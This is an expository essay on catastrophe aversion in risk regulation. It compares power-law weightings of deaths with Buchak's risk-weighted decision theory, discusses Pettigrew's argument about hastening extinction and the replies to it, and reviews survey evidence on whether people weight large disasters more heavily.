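The agency chooses between A and B in one situation, and between C and D in another. Within each pair, both plans have the same outcome in the 89% case. Under Leonard Savage's "sure-thing principle", a close relative of independence, the agency should ignore such a case. Without it, the choice between A and B is the same as the choice between C and D, so anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D.

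The power formula satisfies this requirement. At k = 2, B beats A by 70,000 and D beats C by the same amount. Raising k above about 3.5 reverses both preferences, so no exponent ranks A above B and also D above C. Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² does rank them that way. It scores A at −1,000 and B at −1,009.9, and it scores D at −1,980 and C at −1,987.9.

A defender of A and D can say that A guarantees that half the people survive, which is worth protecting. With C there is no guarantee to protect, so the agency may as well try to save everyone. Expected-utility theory scores each case separately, so it gives no extra weight to a guarantee.

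The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a limitation of expected-utility theory with two coffee drinkers. One cannot tolerate more than one cup, while the other enjoys every cup equally but wants to be sure of a minimum. Both would rather have one cup than toss a coin for two or none, and expected-utility theory can represent this preference only by treating the second cup as worth less to both of them. The exponent k has the same limitation, because it suits someone who thinks that a death is worse in a larger disaster but misdescribes someone who thinks all deaths are equally bad and cares more about the cases in which things go wrong.

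#### Plans that the agency will not carry out

The main problem with breaking independence arises when a decision has stages. Suppose the agency must choose between A and B, and before acting it will learn whether the 89% case has happened. If it has, 1,000 people die under either plan. If it hasn't, 1,000 still die under A, while B has a 10-in-11 chance of no deaths and a 1-in-11 chance of 2,000.

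Under Buchak's rule, the agency's best plan beforehand is A. Once it learns that the 89% case has not happened, A scores −1,000 and B about −347, so it switches to B, even though it had anticipated that it might learn this. The power formula with k = 2 recommends B at both stages. This consistency is a serious point in its favour for a regulator, whose decisions usually come in stages.

People who follow rules like Buchak's may also turn down free information. Supporters of expected utility add that the Allais preferences need no new theory if the outcomes are described fully, because winning nothing after refusing a certain million comes with regret and so is worse than simply winning nothing. But an analyst who can redescribe outcomes freely can make almost any choice consistent with expected utility. The dispute is not settled. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak answers Richard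 Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs, who had both argued that only people who maximise expected utility are rational.

### An argument for earlier extinction

Pettigrew later applied Buchak's theory to longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are to ensure a long future for humanity and to make the lives in it better. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022), he considers four futures, measuring value in years of extraordinarily happy life. The last column gives the weight of each future when r(p) = p^1.5. Pettigrew calls this exponent k, but it applies to probabilities, not deaths.

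| Future | Value | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy: 10 billion people at a time for a billion years | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long and mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^11 | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | about 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

A donor can lower the probability of extinction by one in 100,000 or raise it by the same amount, and the other three probabilities adjust in proportion. Lowering the probability of extinction adds about a billion units of expected value, because the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one. Buchak's rule instead ranks raising it above lowering it, because the happy future contributes about 0.3 trillion units and the miserable one subtracts 1.5 trillion, making survival worse on balance than extinction.

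Under Buchak's rule, the miserable future outweighs the happy one because the rule discounts the happy future, which is improbable. The happy future's weight falls by a factor of 316, while the miserable future's weight rises by a factor of only 1.5. If only the miserable future's weight changed, the happy future would still outweigh it by 67 to 1.

Pettigrew sets out four premises:

- the right choice is the one that the correct decision theory recommends, given some attitudes of the chooser's own and some that morality sets;
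- the correct decision theory is Buchak's;
- choosers should use their own probabilities and attitude to risk, if these are reasonable, but a moral measure of value;
- given the current evidence, a moderately risk-averse person who follows this theory does best by hastening extinction.

A second version extends the conclusion to people who are not risk averse. It replaces the chooser's attitude to risk with a combination of the attitudes of everyone affected, giving more weight to the more cautious. Pettigrew supports this with the example of a leader of a roped group of eight climbers, three of whom would rather turn back than risk a serious fall. He thinks the leader should turn back. But he does not endorse the conclusion about extinction. He expects many readers to see it as a refutation of the longtermist's values or of consequentialism, and says he does not know which lesson to draw.

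### The replies

Pettigrew finds that his result holds whatever the starting probability of extinction. It is less secure if art, science and other achievements add to the value of the happy future without making the miserable one worse. At an exponent of 1.5, multiplying the happy future's value by more than about 2.5 reverses the ranking, but at 1.6 the ranking still holds at a factor of 8.

The probability of the miserable future is a weaker point. Lowering it from one in 10 million to one in 30 million, with the rest of the model unchanged, makes delaying extinction the better choice at 1.5, and nobody has evidence that could distinguish these two figures.

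Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, object that a donor who fears a miserable future has better options than extinction, such as working against permanent totalitarianism, war or factory farming. For the same reduction in the chance of the miserable future, making a happy or middling future more likely is better than making extinction more likely, whatever one's attitude to risk. They add that extinction is unlikely to be voluntary or peaceful. It would more realistically come from disasters such as great-power war or runaway warming, which would also make a miserable future more likely for any survivors. These objections undermine the practical advice but do not show that the ranking of the four futures is wrong.

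Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also reject the appeal to other people's attitudes. They argue that the climber should turn back because the others have not consented to being exposed to serious harm, so the example does not show that cautious attitudes deserve extra weight. Future people raise a further problem, because today's choices affect who will exist and how cautious they will be. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine a parent who could have a child now, with an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life, or a different child later, who would certainly have a satisfactory life. The earlier child would grow up cautious and the later one fond of risk, so whichever child the parent has, that child's attitude to risk implies that the parent should have had the other.

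Their strangest example is an objection to Buchak's rule itself. Two planets, ours and another, share a 70% chance of utopia, worth 100 on each planet, and a 30% chance of dystopia, worth −100 on each. With r(p) = p², one planet's gamble scores −2, slightly worse than extinction at 0. Humanity can die out now and leave the other planet to its gamble, for a score of −2. Or it can delay dying out until it has tried a technology with a 50% chance of preventing civilisation there too. Waiting scores −15.5, although all it adds is a chance to stop a gamble that scores worse than extinction. This is because waiting adds a middle outcome, no civilisation on either planet, which reduces the weight on utopia more than the weight on dystopia. An expected-utility maximiser who thought the gamble worse than extinction would always welcome the chance to stop it.

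### When extinction is not the worst outcome

Pettigrew's argument depends on the possibility of a future worse than extinction, which a formula that counts only deaths cannot represent. Extinction scores 8 billion to the power k, the highest score a single disaster can have. The miserable future and the happy future both score zero, because no disaster cuts lives short in either. Under the formula, preventing extinction is the better choice at every positive exponent, but only because the formula leaves out everything that might count against it.

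An analyst could apply the power formula to the four futures by measuring harm as the shortfall from the long happy future. Extinction then has a shortfall of about 10^19 units and the miserable future has twice that, so the formula counts the miserable future 2^k times as heavily. Preventing extinction moves 100 times as much probability to the happy future as to the miserable one, and almost all the rest goes to futures with about the same shortfall as extinction. Preventing extinction therefore remains worthwhile as long as 2^k − 1 is less than 100, or k is below about 6.7. Buchak's rule reverses the ranking at an exponent of only 1.5 because it reduces the weight of the unlikely happy future, while the power formula leaves that future's probability unchanged.

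## The conflict with fairness between individuals

The power formula depends on how many people die but not on how the danger is divided among them. Regulators often care about that division, and may reject a plan that puts most of a region's risk on one village. An exponent above 1 can favour such a plan, and can also favour a policy that makes every person more likely to die.

### Why equal risks make double deaths likelier

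Suppose two people face independent risks of death, one of 15% and the other of 5%, and a regulator could change both risks to 10%. The expected number of deaths is 0.2 either way.

| Risks | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die | Weighted risk at k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% and 5% | 80.75% | 18.5% | 0.75% | 0.215 |
| 10% and 10% | 81% | 18% | 1% | 0.22 |

A regulator who uses k = 2 will keep the unequal risks. Rheinberger and Treich describe a survey with these percentages in which nearly everyone chose equal risks.

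The decision analyst Ralph Keeney, in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), showed that this conflict is general. Write s for the sum of the two risks and q for the chance that both people die. Exactly one dies with probability s − 2q, so:

R = (s − 2q) + 2^k × q = s + (2^k − 2) × q

If the risks are independent, q is their product, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. Equalising the risks therefore raises R whenever k is above 1.

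The same argument works in a larger population. Let m be the number of deaths among everyone else. Moving risk between the two people changes R by the change in q times the average of:

(m + 2)^k − 2(m + 1)^k + m^k

This is how much more weight the second death gets than the first, and it is positive for every k above 1. Narrowing the gap between two people's risks therefore raises the weighted risk.

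Hammitt and Treich (2021), in *Fatality Risk Regulation*, compare a population in which everyone faces a small equal risk with one in which two people each face a risk of one half. With 1,000 people and one expected death, the weighted risk at k = 2 is 1.999 when the risk is equal and 1.5 when two people bear it all. It is lowest, at 1, when one person is certain to die and everyone else is safe.

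An exponent above 1 also reverses the usual priority for people in the most danger. Suppose two people face independent risks of 15% and 5%, and k = 2. Lowering the higher risk by one percentage point reduces R by 0.011, while lowering the other by the same amount reduces it by 0.013. Under this formula, the regulator should pay about 18% more to protect the safer person. In *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction* (2013), Adler, Hammitt and Treich prove a general version of this result for independent risks.

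For the small risks that regulators usually handle, however, the effect is tiny. Suppose a plant could expose 1,000 residents to a risk of one in a million each, or 10 residents to a risk of one in 10,000 each. Either way, the expected number of deaths is 0.001. At k = 2, the less equal option, exposing only 10 residents, has a lower weighted risk, but only by about 0.01%, so even a slight preference for equality would outweigh the difference.

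Keeney's result also requires the analyst to weight the total number of deaths. If the analyst weights each death as a separate accident instead, both arrangements in the two-person example score 0.2, and the conflict disappears.

### When people's risks are connected

People who live near the same reactor do not face independent risks from it. In *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2018) argue that Keeney's assumption of independence makes his result less relevant to real catastrophes. They work out when a stronger correlation between two people's risks makes the overall risk more catastrophic.

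In the two-person formula, correlation affects R through q. Suppose two guards take turns at a post, and there is a 20% chance of an attack that kills whoever is on duty. If one guard works three quarters of the hours, that guard's risk is 15% and the other's is 5%. If they share the hours equally, each faces 10%. They can never both die, so q is zero and equalizing their risks leaves R at 0.2.

Now suppose the two guards sleep in a building that has a 10% chance of collapsing and killing them both. Each still faces a 10% risk, but q is now 10%. At k = 2, connecting the risks in this way raises R from 0.22 to 0.4, whereas equalising the independent risks raised it only from 0.215 to 0.22.

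Rheinberger and Treich note that the conflict still holds when people's risks are not independent, provided that moving risk from the more exposed person to the less exposed one does not reduce the correlation between their risks. A move that does reduce the correlation, such as replacing two separate dangerous jobs with one shared rota, may make the risks both more equal and less catastrophic.

### Diamond's coin toss

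In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond used a coin toss to argue that a fair chance matters in itself. Rheinberger and Treich adapt his example to life and death, with two people and three possible arrangements:

- Shared fate: both live if the coin lands heads, and both die if it lands tails.
- Lottery: one person dies, and the coin decides which.
- Named victim: the same person dies however the coin lands.

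Each arrangement has one expected death. The lottery and the shared fate give each person a 50% chance of survival. The lottery and the named victim both result in exactly one death, so any formula that depends only on the number of deaths gives them the same score. At k = 2, the power-law formula gives both a score of 1 and the shared fate a score of 2.

Economists usually compare such arrangements with a social welfare function, a rule that turns everyone's well-being into one score. Here, a person who lives has a well-being of 1 and a person who dies has 0. The utilitarian function adds up well-being in each possible outcome and takes the average over those outcomes.

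Prioritarian functions give more weight to improving the lives of people who are badly off by applying a concave function, such as the square root, to each person's well-being before adding. One version takes the square root of each person's expected well-being before the event, which favours people with poor chances, while another takes the square root of what each person actually gets. If the only outcomes are living (1) and dying (0), the second version ranks the three arrangements equally, because the square roots of 1 and 0 are still 1 and 0.

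The economist Marc Fleurbaey, in *Assessing risky social situations* (2009), adds a step. For each outcome, he finds the level of well-being that would be just as good if everyone had it, which economists call the "equally distributed equivalent". He then averages these levels over the outcomes. With the square root, one survivor and one death are as good as two people who each have a well-being of 0.25. The average well-being is 0.5, so the penalty for inequality is 0.25.

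Bommier and Zuber proposed a function in 2008 that can express aversion to catastrophe. For m survivors it gives a score of:

(1 − (1 − ε)^m) / ε

When ε is 0.5, the first survivor adds 1 to the score and the second adds 0.5. The scores below use this value of ε and the square root for the prioritarian functions. Higher scores are better.

| Social welfare function | Shared fate | Lottery | Named victim |
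|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prioritarian, before the event | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Prioritarian, after the event | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equally distributed equivalent | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bommier and Zuber | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |

Only Bommier and Zuber's function ranks the arrangements as the power formula does, but the two rules treat large disasters very differently. In their function, each further death counts 1/(1 − ε) times as much as the one before. If ε is 0.001, the 1,000th death counts 2.7 times as much as the first, and the 10,000th about 22,000 times as much. Under the power formula with k = 1.2, these multiples are about 4.8 and 7.6.

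*Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (Keeney and Winkler, 1985) distinguishes fairness before the event, when people face risks, from fairness after it, when some have died. The lottery is fair only before the event, while the shared fate is fair both before and after, which is why it scores highest on the equally distributed equivalent.

The lottery gives both people the same risk and rules out a double death, with no more expected deaths than the alternatives. Lichtenstein and colleagues, whom Rheinberger and Treich quote, therefore went too far in concluding that a policy can achieve only one of three goals: fewest deaths, equal risk and no catastrophe. A regulator who wants equal risks and also uses k = 2 can consistently favour the lottery over the other two arrangements.

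No function in the table puts the lottery alone in first place. A hybrid that averaged the before-event prioritarian score with Bommier and Zuber's would, because the lottery has the top score on both. Fleurbaey objects that mixing scores from before and after the event combines the drawbacks of both approaches.

### A choice that leaves everyone less safe

A catastrophe-averse planner can also disagree with every person whose life is at stake. Suppose 1,000 people must face one of two dangers. Under the first, each has an independent 1.1% risk of death. Under the second, there is a 1% chance that they all die, and otherwise they all live.

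| Danger | Each person's risk | R at k = 1 | R at k = 1.2 | R at k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent deaths | 1.1% | 11 | about 18 | about 132 |
| Shared fate | 1% | 10 | about 40 | 10,000 |

Everyone is safer under the shared fate. If they care only about surviving, all 1,000 would vote for it. A planner who uses any exponent k above about 1.02, such as 1.2 or 2, would overrule them.

The planner would prefer the independent danger even if it gave each person a much higher chance of dying than the shared danger does. With k = 1.2, this holds until each person's risk reaches 2.1%, about twice their risk from the shared danger. With k = 2, it holds until each person's risk is almost 10%.

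This violates the Pareto principle for prospects, which holds that society should prefer an option if it gives everyone better prospects, meaning the chances they face before anyone knows what will happen. The violation arises because n^k depends on whether deaths occur together, which can't be determined from each individual's chance of dying.

Nor can a different exponent above 1 avoid the problem. Suppose exactly n people out of N will die, chosen by a fair lottery. Each person's risk is n/N. Now suppose instead that all N people die together with probability n/N. Each person's risk is the same as before, so if society should be indifferent whenever everyone is, the weight w must satisfy:

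w(n) = (n/N) × w(N)

The weight is therefore proportional to the number of deaths (k = 1). Exponents below 1 have the opposite problem of favoring shared risks. At k = 0.8, the planner would choose a shared 1.1% risk over independent risks of 1% each.

The economist John Harsanyi proved a more general result in 1955. If society ranks risks by expected utility and respects the Pareto principle for prospects, its score must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The power formula ranks risks by expected utility, which gave it an advantage over Buchak's rule in decisions with several stages. It must therefore violate the Pareto principle for prospects when the exponent is not 1.

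The violation does not always occur. If all risks are independent, lowering anyone's risk always lowers R, so the formula never opposes a change that makes everyone safer. In *Evaluating life or death prospects*, Bovens and Fleurbaey (2012) also find that there is more room to reconcile aims about prospects with aims about outcomes when people can only live or die than in Harsanyi's general setting. Adler and colleagues point out that the catastrophe-averse functions they study violate the Pareto principle only when the planner is uncertain about what will happen.

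### Fleurbaey's reply

Fleurbaey argues that the Pareto principle is much less compelling for prospects than for final outcomes. Suppose Ann and Bob can each have a well-being of 2 for certain, or a coin toss can give one of them 4 and the other 0. Each has an expected well-being of 2 either way, so neither has a preference. But an observer knows that the coin toss will leave one person with 4 and the other with 0, and an impartial observer doesn't need to know which person gets which.

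If Ann and Bob knew how the coin would land, one would favour the toss and the other would oppose it. Fleurbaey calls their present indifference an "ignorant" preference, and thinks welfare economics normally gives priority to informed ones. An observer who already knows the final distribution may therefore overrule them and choose the certain outcome of 2 each, which the eventual loser would want.

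In his larger example, climate change will either benefit the high latitudes and harm the low ones, or do the reverse. Everyone's expected well-being is unchanged, but in both cases the final distribution will be much worse than without climate change. A planner who looked only at individual prospects would call the change harmless, even though it is certain to do harm.

This is a good reason to doubt the Pareto principle for prospects, but it does not help the planner who overruled the 1,000 people. When the dangers are independent, the planner can roughly foresee that about 11 people will die and 989 will live. When the people share one fate, the planner knows no more than they do about the outcome. Fleurbaey says that this lack of information is why a planner should respect unanimous preferences about equal risks.

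Fleurbaey's own criterion supports the 1,000 people. With the square root, the equally distributed equivalent is 0.99 for the shared fate and about 0.978 for the independent danger. Any aversion to inequality gives the same ranking, because the independent danger separates people into survivors and victims and also kills more of them on average. His reply could support an exponent above 1 only if the planner preferred unequal outcomes.

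Fleurbaey also thinks the idea that society should avoid a widespread catastrophe, whatever else it must give up, may appeal only to people who worry that a catastrophe for one generation would endanger the next. He rejects it as a reason to overrule people who share the same fate, because the population he considers already includes everyone relevant, with future generations if necessary.

#### People whom the choice does not affect

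Under Fleurbaey's approach, a choice about one group's risks can depend on how well off an unaffected group is, because the equally distributed equivalent depends on the well-being of the whole population. If the population includes past generations, the well-being of the dead can change what the living should do. Fleurbaey considers this a more serious challenge than the ordinary Pareto objection.

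The power formula has the same defect when the analyst weights total deaths. In the example of the 1,000 people, if 5,000 others will die that year whatever the planner does, the shared fate has the lower weighted risk at k = 2. The planner now prefers it, as the 1,000 do. More than 5,000 people die of other causes every week in a large country, so the planner's advice depends on whether these unrelated deaths are included in the total.

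Bommier and Zuber's function avoids this reversal. A person whose fate is certain contributes the same factor to one term of the function under every option, so the ranking doesn't change. Weighting each accident separately also avoids it, but then the analyst has to decide which deaths belong to the same accident.

Fleurbaey considers a narrower Pareto principle, under which society should follow a group's unanimous preference if its members share the same risk and everyone else's fate is certain. He combines this with a basic condition of rationality, that an option is at least as good if it turns out better whatever happens. He proves that a planner who accepts both must again rank prospects by a weighted sum of individual expected utilities. If every life has the same weight, this means minimising expected deaths, with k = 1.

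### Schelling's family

If one of four aircraft is defective, each member of Schelling's family has a one-in-four chance of dying whether they fly together or apart, so the choice doesn't affect fairness before the event. Flying together ensures that they share the same fate. Rheinberger and Treich say that a planner who dislikes inequality after the event prefers this and so has "common-fate preferences".

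The family also has a practical reason, which is grief. Let g be the harm of bereavement to each survivor, measured as a fraction of a death. If they fly apart, one dies and three grieve, for a total of 1 + 3g. If they fly together, the weighted risk is one quarter of 4^k, and nobody in the family is left to grieve. Flying together is better when:

4^(k−1) < 1 + 3g

At k = 1, any grief is enough to justify keeping the family together. At k = 1.2, each survivor's grief has to count for about 11% of a death, and at k = 2 for more than a whole death. A planner with a mild aversion to catastrophe could therefore agree with Schelling, while one who uses k = 2 would probably make the family split up.

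However, the wish to avoid bereavement gives no reason to put four strangers from different families on the same plane, because their relatives will grieve whether they die together or on separate planes.

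## What people choose when asked

Many government agencies give large accidents extra weight because they believe society wants it. Swiss agencies, for example, used an exponent k above 1 in their risk estimates, and Switzerland's 2005 national strategy on natural hazards promoted the practice. Rheinberger (2010), in *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*, pointed out that nobody had shown that ordinary people want this. In most studies of the question, the majority of participants chose as if k were below 1.

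Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results, published between 1981 and 2012, from studies that asked people to act as a social planner and choose between risks to other people's lives. They classify 13 as catastrophe acceptance, three as catastrophe aversion and three as mixed. This count gives a survey of 22 people the same weight as a survey of several hundred, and some of the 13 results contain little information about k.

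### A certain loss or a gamble

The simplest method offers a choice between a fixed number of certain deaths and a gamble with the same expected deaths. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. Under one programme, 400 people die. Under the other, there is a one-in-three chance that nobody dies and a two-in-three chance that all 600 do. The weighted risks are:

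certain deaths: 400^k

gamble: (2/3) × 600^k

They are equal at k = 1. An exponent above 1 favours the certain deaths, and an exponent below 1 favours the gamble.

Tversky and Kahneman gave some participants this description and told others that the options were to save 200 people for certain or take a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. James Druckman repeated the experiment in 2001 and added a version that mentioned both deaths and lives saved. The table, based on Rheinberger and Treich's account, shows the share who chose the certain outcome.

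| Wording | Tversky and Kahneman | Druckman |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 72% | 68.1% |
| Deaths | 22% | 22.8% |
| Both | not asked | 43% |

The programmes are the same in every row, so no single exponent fits the majority choice in both of the first two rows. Dozens of other experiments have found the same pattern. With Druckman's combined wording, the most neutral of the three, 57% took the gamble.

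Baruch Fischhoff thought that people naturally describe such choices in terms of deaths. In a 1983 study he used that wording with death tolls between 100 and 100,000, and at least 70% of participants chose the gamble in every version. This is strong evidence against catastrophe aversion if Fischhoff was right about the natural wording, but Druckman's results suggest that the majority would have been smaller if the questions had also mentioned survivors.

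People's choices also depend on the death tolls they have recently seen. Olivola and Sagara (2009, also reviewed by Rheinberger and Treich) found that participants answered the disease problem differently after seeing differently shaped distributions of death tolls. They concluded that people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they have seen. If so, people's answers might imply a different exponent in a country with frequent disasters than in a country with few.

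A gamble can also attract people because it offers a chance that nobody dies. In 1982 Hammerton and colleagues asked 118 people whether society should sacrifice one anonymous person so that 99 others would survive, or let each of the 100 face an independent 1% risk of death. One hundred respondents approved of the sacrifice, which counts as catastrophe aversion because the gamble has a 26% chance of killing two or more people. When Keller and Sarin offered the same choice in 1988, 42 of 53 people preferred the gamble. These results conflict, and neither is much evidence about catastrophes, since the chance of five or more deaths was about 0.3%.

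### Two gambles

Other researchers let people choose between two risky options, so that nobody has to accept certain deaths. In Keller and Sarin's example, 100 islanders, 50 in the north and 50 in the south, each have a 15% chance of dying from a disease. A health officer has 3,000 milligrams of serum. If everyone gets 30 milligrams, each person's risk falls to 10%. If only the northerners get serum, at 60 milligrams each, their risk falls to 5% and the southerners' stays at 15%. Either way, the expected number of deaths is 10.

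All but one of the 53 participants gave everyone the same dose. Because equal independent risks make large death tolls slightly more likely, Rheinberger and Treich count this as catastrophe acceptance. But the difference between the plans is tiny. At k = 2 the weighted risk is the average of n², which equals the square of the mean plus the variance:

same dose for everyone: 100 + 9 = 109

serum for northerners only: 100 + 8.75 = 108.75

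The equal plan, which gives everyone the same dose, is 0.23% worse at k = 2 and about 0.03% worse at k = 1.2, so even someone strongly averse to catastrophe could choose it out of a slight preference for fairness. Keller and Sarin also asked which option was fairer, and the answers matched people's choices almost perfectly. The near-unanimous vote shows how much people value equal treatment, but it is compatible with almost any exponent.

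#### Measuring the curve

The tradeoff method avoids this problem by changing only the numbers of deaths. Suppose a participant compares two options, each decided by a coin toss:

- heads 100 people die, tails 50 die;
- heads x people die, tails 10 die.

The participant names the x that makes the two options equally bad. Going from 100 deaths to x is then as bad as going from 10 to 50. The researcher puts x in place of 100 and asks again, which produces a series of death tolls that are equally far apart in badness. Both options use the same coin, so the steps stay equal even if participants misjudge the probabilities. Here are the answers that three exponents would produce:

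| k | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 154 | 213 | 275 |
| 1 | 140 | 180 | 220 |
| 1.2 | 130 | 159 | 187 |

The steps widen when k is below 1, because making the outcome worse by the same amount takes more additional deaths each time.

Abrahamsson and Tehler (2006), in *Risk preferences regarding multiple fatalities*, applied a tradeoff method to 87 people in Sweden, in two groups with professional or educational knowledge of risk and crisis management. The tolls ranged from 0 to 1,000 deaths, and most participants' curves implied catastrophe acceptance. Rheinberger studied lay people and hazard experts using tolls of 1 to 100, and neither group was averse to large accidents. Rheinberger and Treich report that in both studies, most participants had an estimated exponent below 1. These studies are better evidence about k than the islanders' serum, because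 their questions were not about which group should bear the risk.

Hubert and colleagues got the opposite result in 1991 from 22 high-ranking French public administrators. They asked what probability of an accident with 100 or 1,000 deaths would be as bad as a one-in-ten chance of an accident with 10. For an accident with n deaths, the formula gives this probability as:

p = 0.1 × (10/n)^k

An official with k = 1 would answer one in 100 for the accident with 100 deaths and one in 1,000 for the accident with 1,000. With k = 2, the answers would be one in 1,000 and one in 100,000. The administrators were strongly averse to catastrophe, but there were only 22 of them, and they were responsible for local safety. Rheinberger and Treich warn that the administrators may have considered constraints on their own decisions as well as the harm.

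### Which accidents to prevent

For *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked several hundred students whether they would rather spend a safety budget on reducing the frequency of single-death accidents or of accidents that kill 300 people. More than 70% chose the single-death accidents, even though reducing the large ones meant 10% fewer expected deaths.

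In 1995, Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people a similar question about the London Underground. 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. When asked how to spend a safety budget, 23% preferred to prevent large accidents.

Carlsson and colleagues surveyed members of the public and public administrators about road safety in Sweden in 2012. The public preferred preventing frequent accidents with one death to preventing large accidents. Among the administrators, about 40% preferred to prevent the frequent accidents, another 40% preferred to prevent the large ones, and 20% had no preference.

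Rheinberger and Bründl (2008), in *Standing in the Shoes of Hazard Managers*, asked 450 lay people to imagine they were responsible for protecting roads from avalanches. In each of three situations, they could protect only one of two roads, which differed in the frequency of accidents and the expected number of deaths. On average, their choices implied an exponent below 1, whereas Swiss agencies had assumed one above 1.

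Rheinberger estimated the exponent k for road accidents with a discrete choice experiment, in which people choose repeatedly between policies that differ in several ways. The policies had between one and six deaths a year, and he estimated k = 0.84. At that value, an accident with six deaths weighs as much as about 4.5 single-death accidents.

Itaoka and colleagues found catastrophe aversion with the same method in 2006. They asked people how much they would pay to reduce deaths from fossil-fuel and nuclear power generation. The nuclear accidents involved 4,000 to 20,000 deaths. According to Rheinberger and Treich, participants focused on how many people an accident would kill rather than how likely it was.

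That pattern may not come from a belief that deaths count for more in a large accident. Suppose someone judges accidents by the score f^a × n^b, where f is the frequency, and a and b measure how strongly the person responds to frequency and to deaths. This person ranks accidents exactly as the power formula does with:

k = b / a

A person who counts every death equally (b = 1) will look like someone with k = 2 if they respond too weakly to frequency (a = 0.5), and like someone with k = 0.84 if they respond a little too strongly (a = 1.19). Rheinberger and Bründl describe their participants as giving more weight to the probability of any death than to the exact number of victims. The results of both the nuclear and road experiments could therefore reflect how people handle probabilities, rather than any special view about large accidents.

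### Experiments with real money

Experiments can't use real deaths, but economists have studied whether people prefer shared risks when money is at stake. Friedl and colleagues (2014) found that participants would pay more to insure against a loss that struck people independently than against one that struck everyone together. This suggests that people mind a loss less when others suffer it too, which is consistent with catastrophe acceptance. For gains, Rohde and Rohde (2011) found that people prefer independent risks.

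In a game that Milinski and colleagues designed in 2008, six players received €40 each and could contribute to a common fund over ten rounds. Everyone kept their remaining money if the fund reached €120, but otherwise had a 90% chance of losing it. If every player contributed €2 a round, each would keep €20 for certain, compared with an expected €4 if nobody contributed. Yet only half of the ten groups reached the target.

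The other groups' failure does not show that they accepted the catastrophe, because each player was better off if others paid, and players could not talk to coordinate their contributions. In later versions, groups were much more successful when players could communicate. The results are therefore better evidence of how groups fail to cooperate than of how bad people think a shared loss is.

### Why people may prefer fewer accidents to smaller ones

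One explanation for exponents below 1 is psychophysical numbing, the tendency to become less sensitive to each additional death as the numbers grow. It resembles Weber's law in perception, by which people easily notice a small weight added to an empty hand but not the same weight added to a heavy load. In 1997 Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found that people were largely insensitive to how many lives an intervention would save when the number at risk was increasing. Rheinberger and Treich mention several possible causes, including that large numbers arouse little emotion and that thinking about the people one cannot save makes helping less satisfying.

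If numbing explains the answers, they are weak evidence about what people value. Someone may feel little difference between 900 deaths and 1,000 without believing that the last 100 people matter less, and might even want a formula to give those deaths full weight.

Rheinberger and Treich suggest that dislike of unequal outcomes is perhaps the most important explanation. It fits the islanders' serum and the refusal to sacrifice one person for 99, but not the London Underground, where the same number of people die in both cases and the question gives no information about who was at greater risk.

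Accountability may explain that result better. Asked follow-up questions, Rheinberger's participants said the planner should answer for repeated small accidents, but they treated rare large ones as chance events. On this view, 30 separate accidents are worse because someone should have learned from the earlier ones. This judgement is about blame, so it would change if investigators found that managers had ignored warnings before a large accident.

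Dread may explain why nuclear power produced a different result from roads. People rarely encounter the nuclear hazard and have little control over an accident, while they drive every day and feel in control. Recent events can also have a large effect. After the Fukushima accident, Huang and colleagues found that people living near a nuclear plant in China rated an accident as much more likely and the risk as much less acceptable than before. A regulator who used a survey to estimate the public's exponent just after a disaster might get a different value by repeating it a few years later.

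The majority's answers are more surprising because people typically give small probabilities too much weight, which should make rare catastrophes seem worse. Bruhin and colleagues analysed almost 18,000 decisions about money and found that roughly 80% of the 448 people who made them departed significantly from weighting outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. Rheinberger and Treich think other influences probably outweigh this tendency when lives are at stake.

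### From hundreds of deaths to billions

Participants in these studies knew that nobody would live or die because of their answers. Most had never made such a choice for a whole society. Researchers also usually asked them to consider one problem in isolation and ignore what safety would cost. These weaknesses affect both the studies that found catastrophe aversion and those that did not.

Most of the choices involved fewer than 1,000 deaths. The largest tolls in Rheinberger and Treich's table, 2,000 to 200 million deaths, come from a ranking exercise in Sunstein's 2007 book. Rheinberger and Treich classify its result as catastrophe acceptance but give no sample size or percentages, so it is weak evidence. No study in the table is more recent than 2012, so all the participants made their choices before the Covid-19 pandemic.

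Extending the results to extinction gives strange answers. At k = 0.84, a disaster that killed all 8 billion people would weigh as much as 208 million separate accidents that each killed one person, so each death in it would count for about 2.6% of a death on its own. Participants did not express this view, since the experiment asked only about one to six road deaths. These figures come from assuming that only the ratio between two death tolls matters, at every scale, which the experiment could not test.

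An exponent above 1 measured on industrial accidents would be no safer to extend to global catastrophes. Hubert's officials may well have had good reasons to fear an accident with 1,000 deaths, such as the limits of local hospitals, but those reasons would not help them judge how much worse it is to lose the whole world than to lose half of it.

### Whether a regulator should follow the answers

Agencies that justify an exponent above 1 by saying the public is averse to catastrophes are making a factual claim that surveys count against. Rheinberger and Treich conclude that most participants, who were mainly Americans and Europeans, did not want regulators to adopt catastrophe-averse policies. An agency could still defend the exponent on moral grounds rather than on public preference.

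If the agency had to follow survey answers, however, it would have to adopt an exponent below 1. At k = 0.84, an accident with 1,000 deaths weighs as much as about 331 single-death accidents, so the agency would prevent 332 single-death accidents rather than one that kills 1,000 people. The objection that an exponent above 1 sometimes leads to more deaths applies equally to an exponent below 1.

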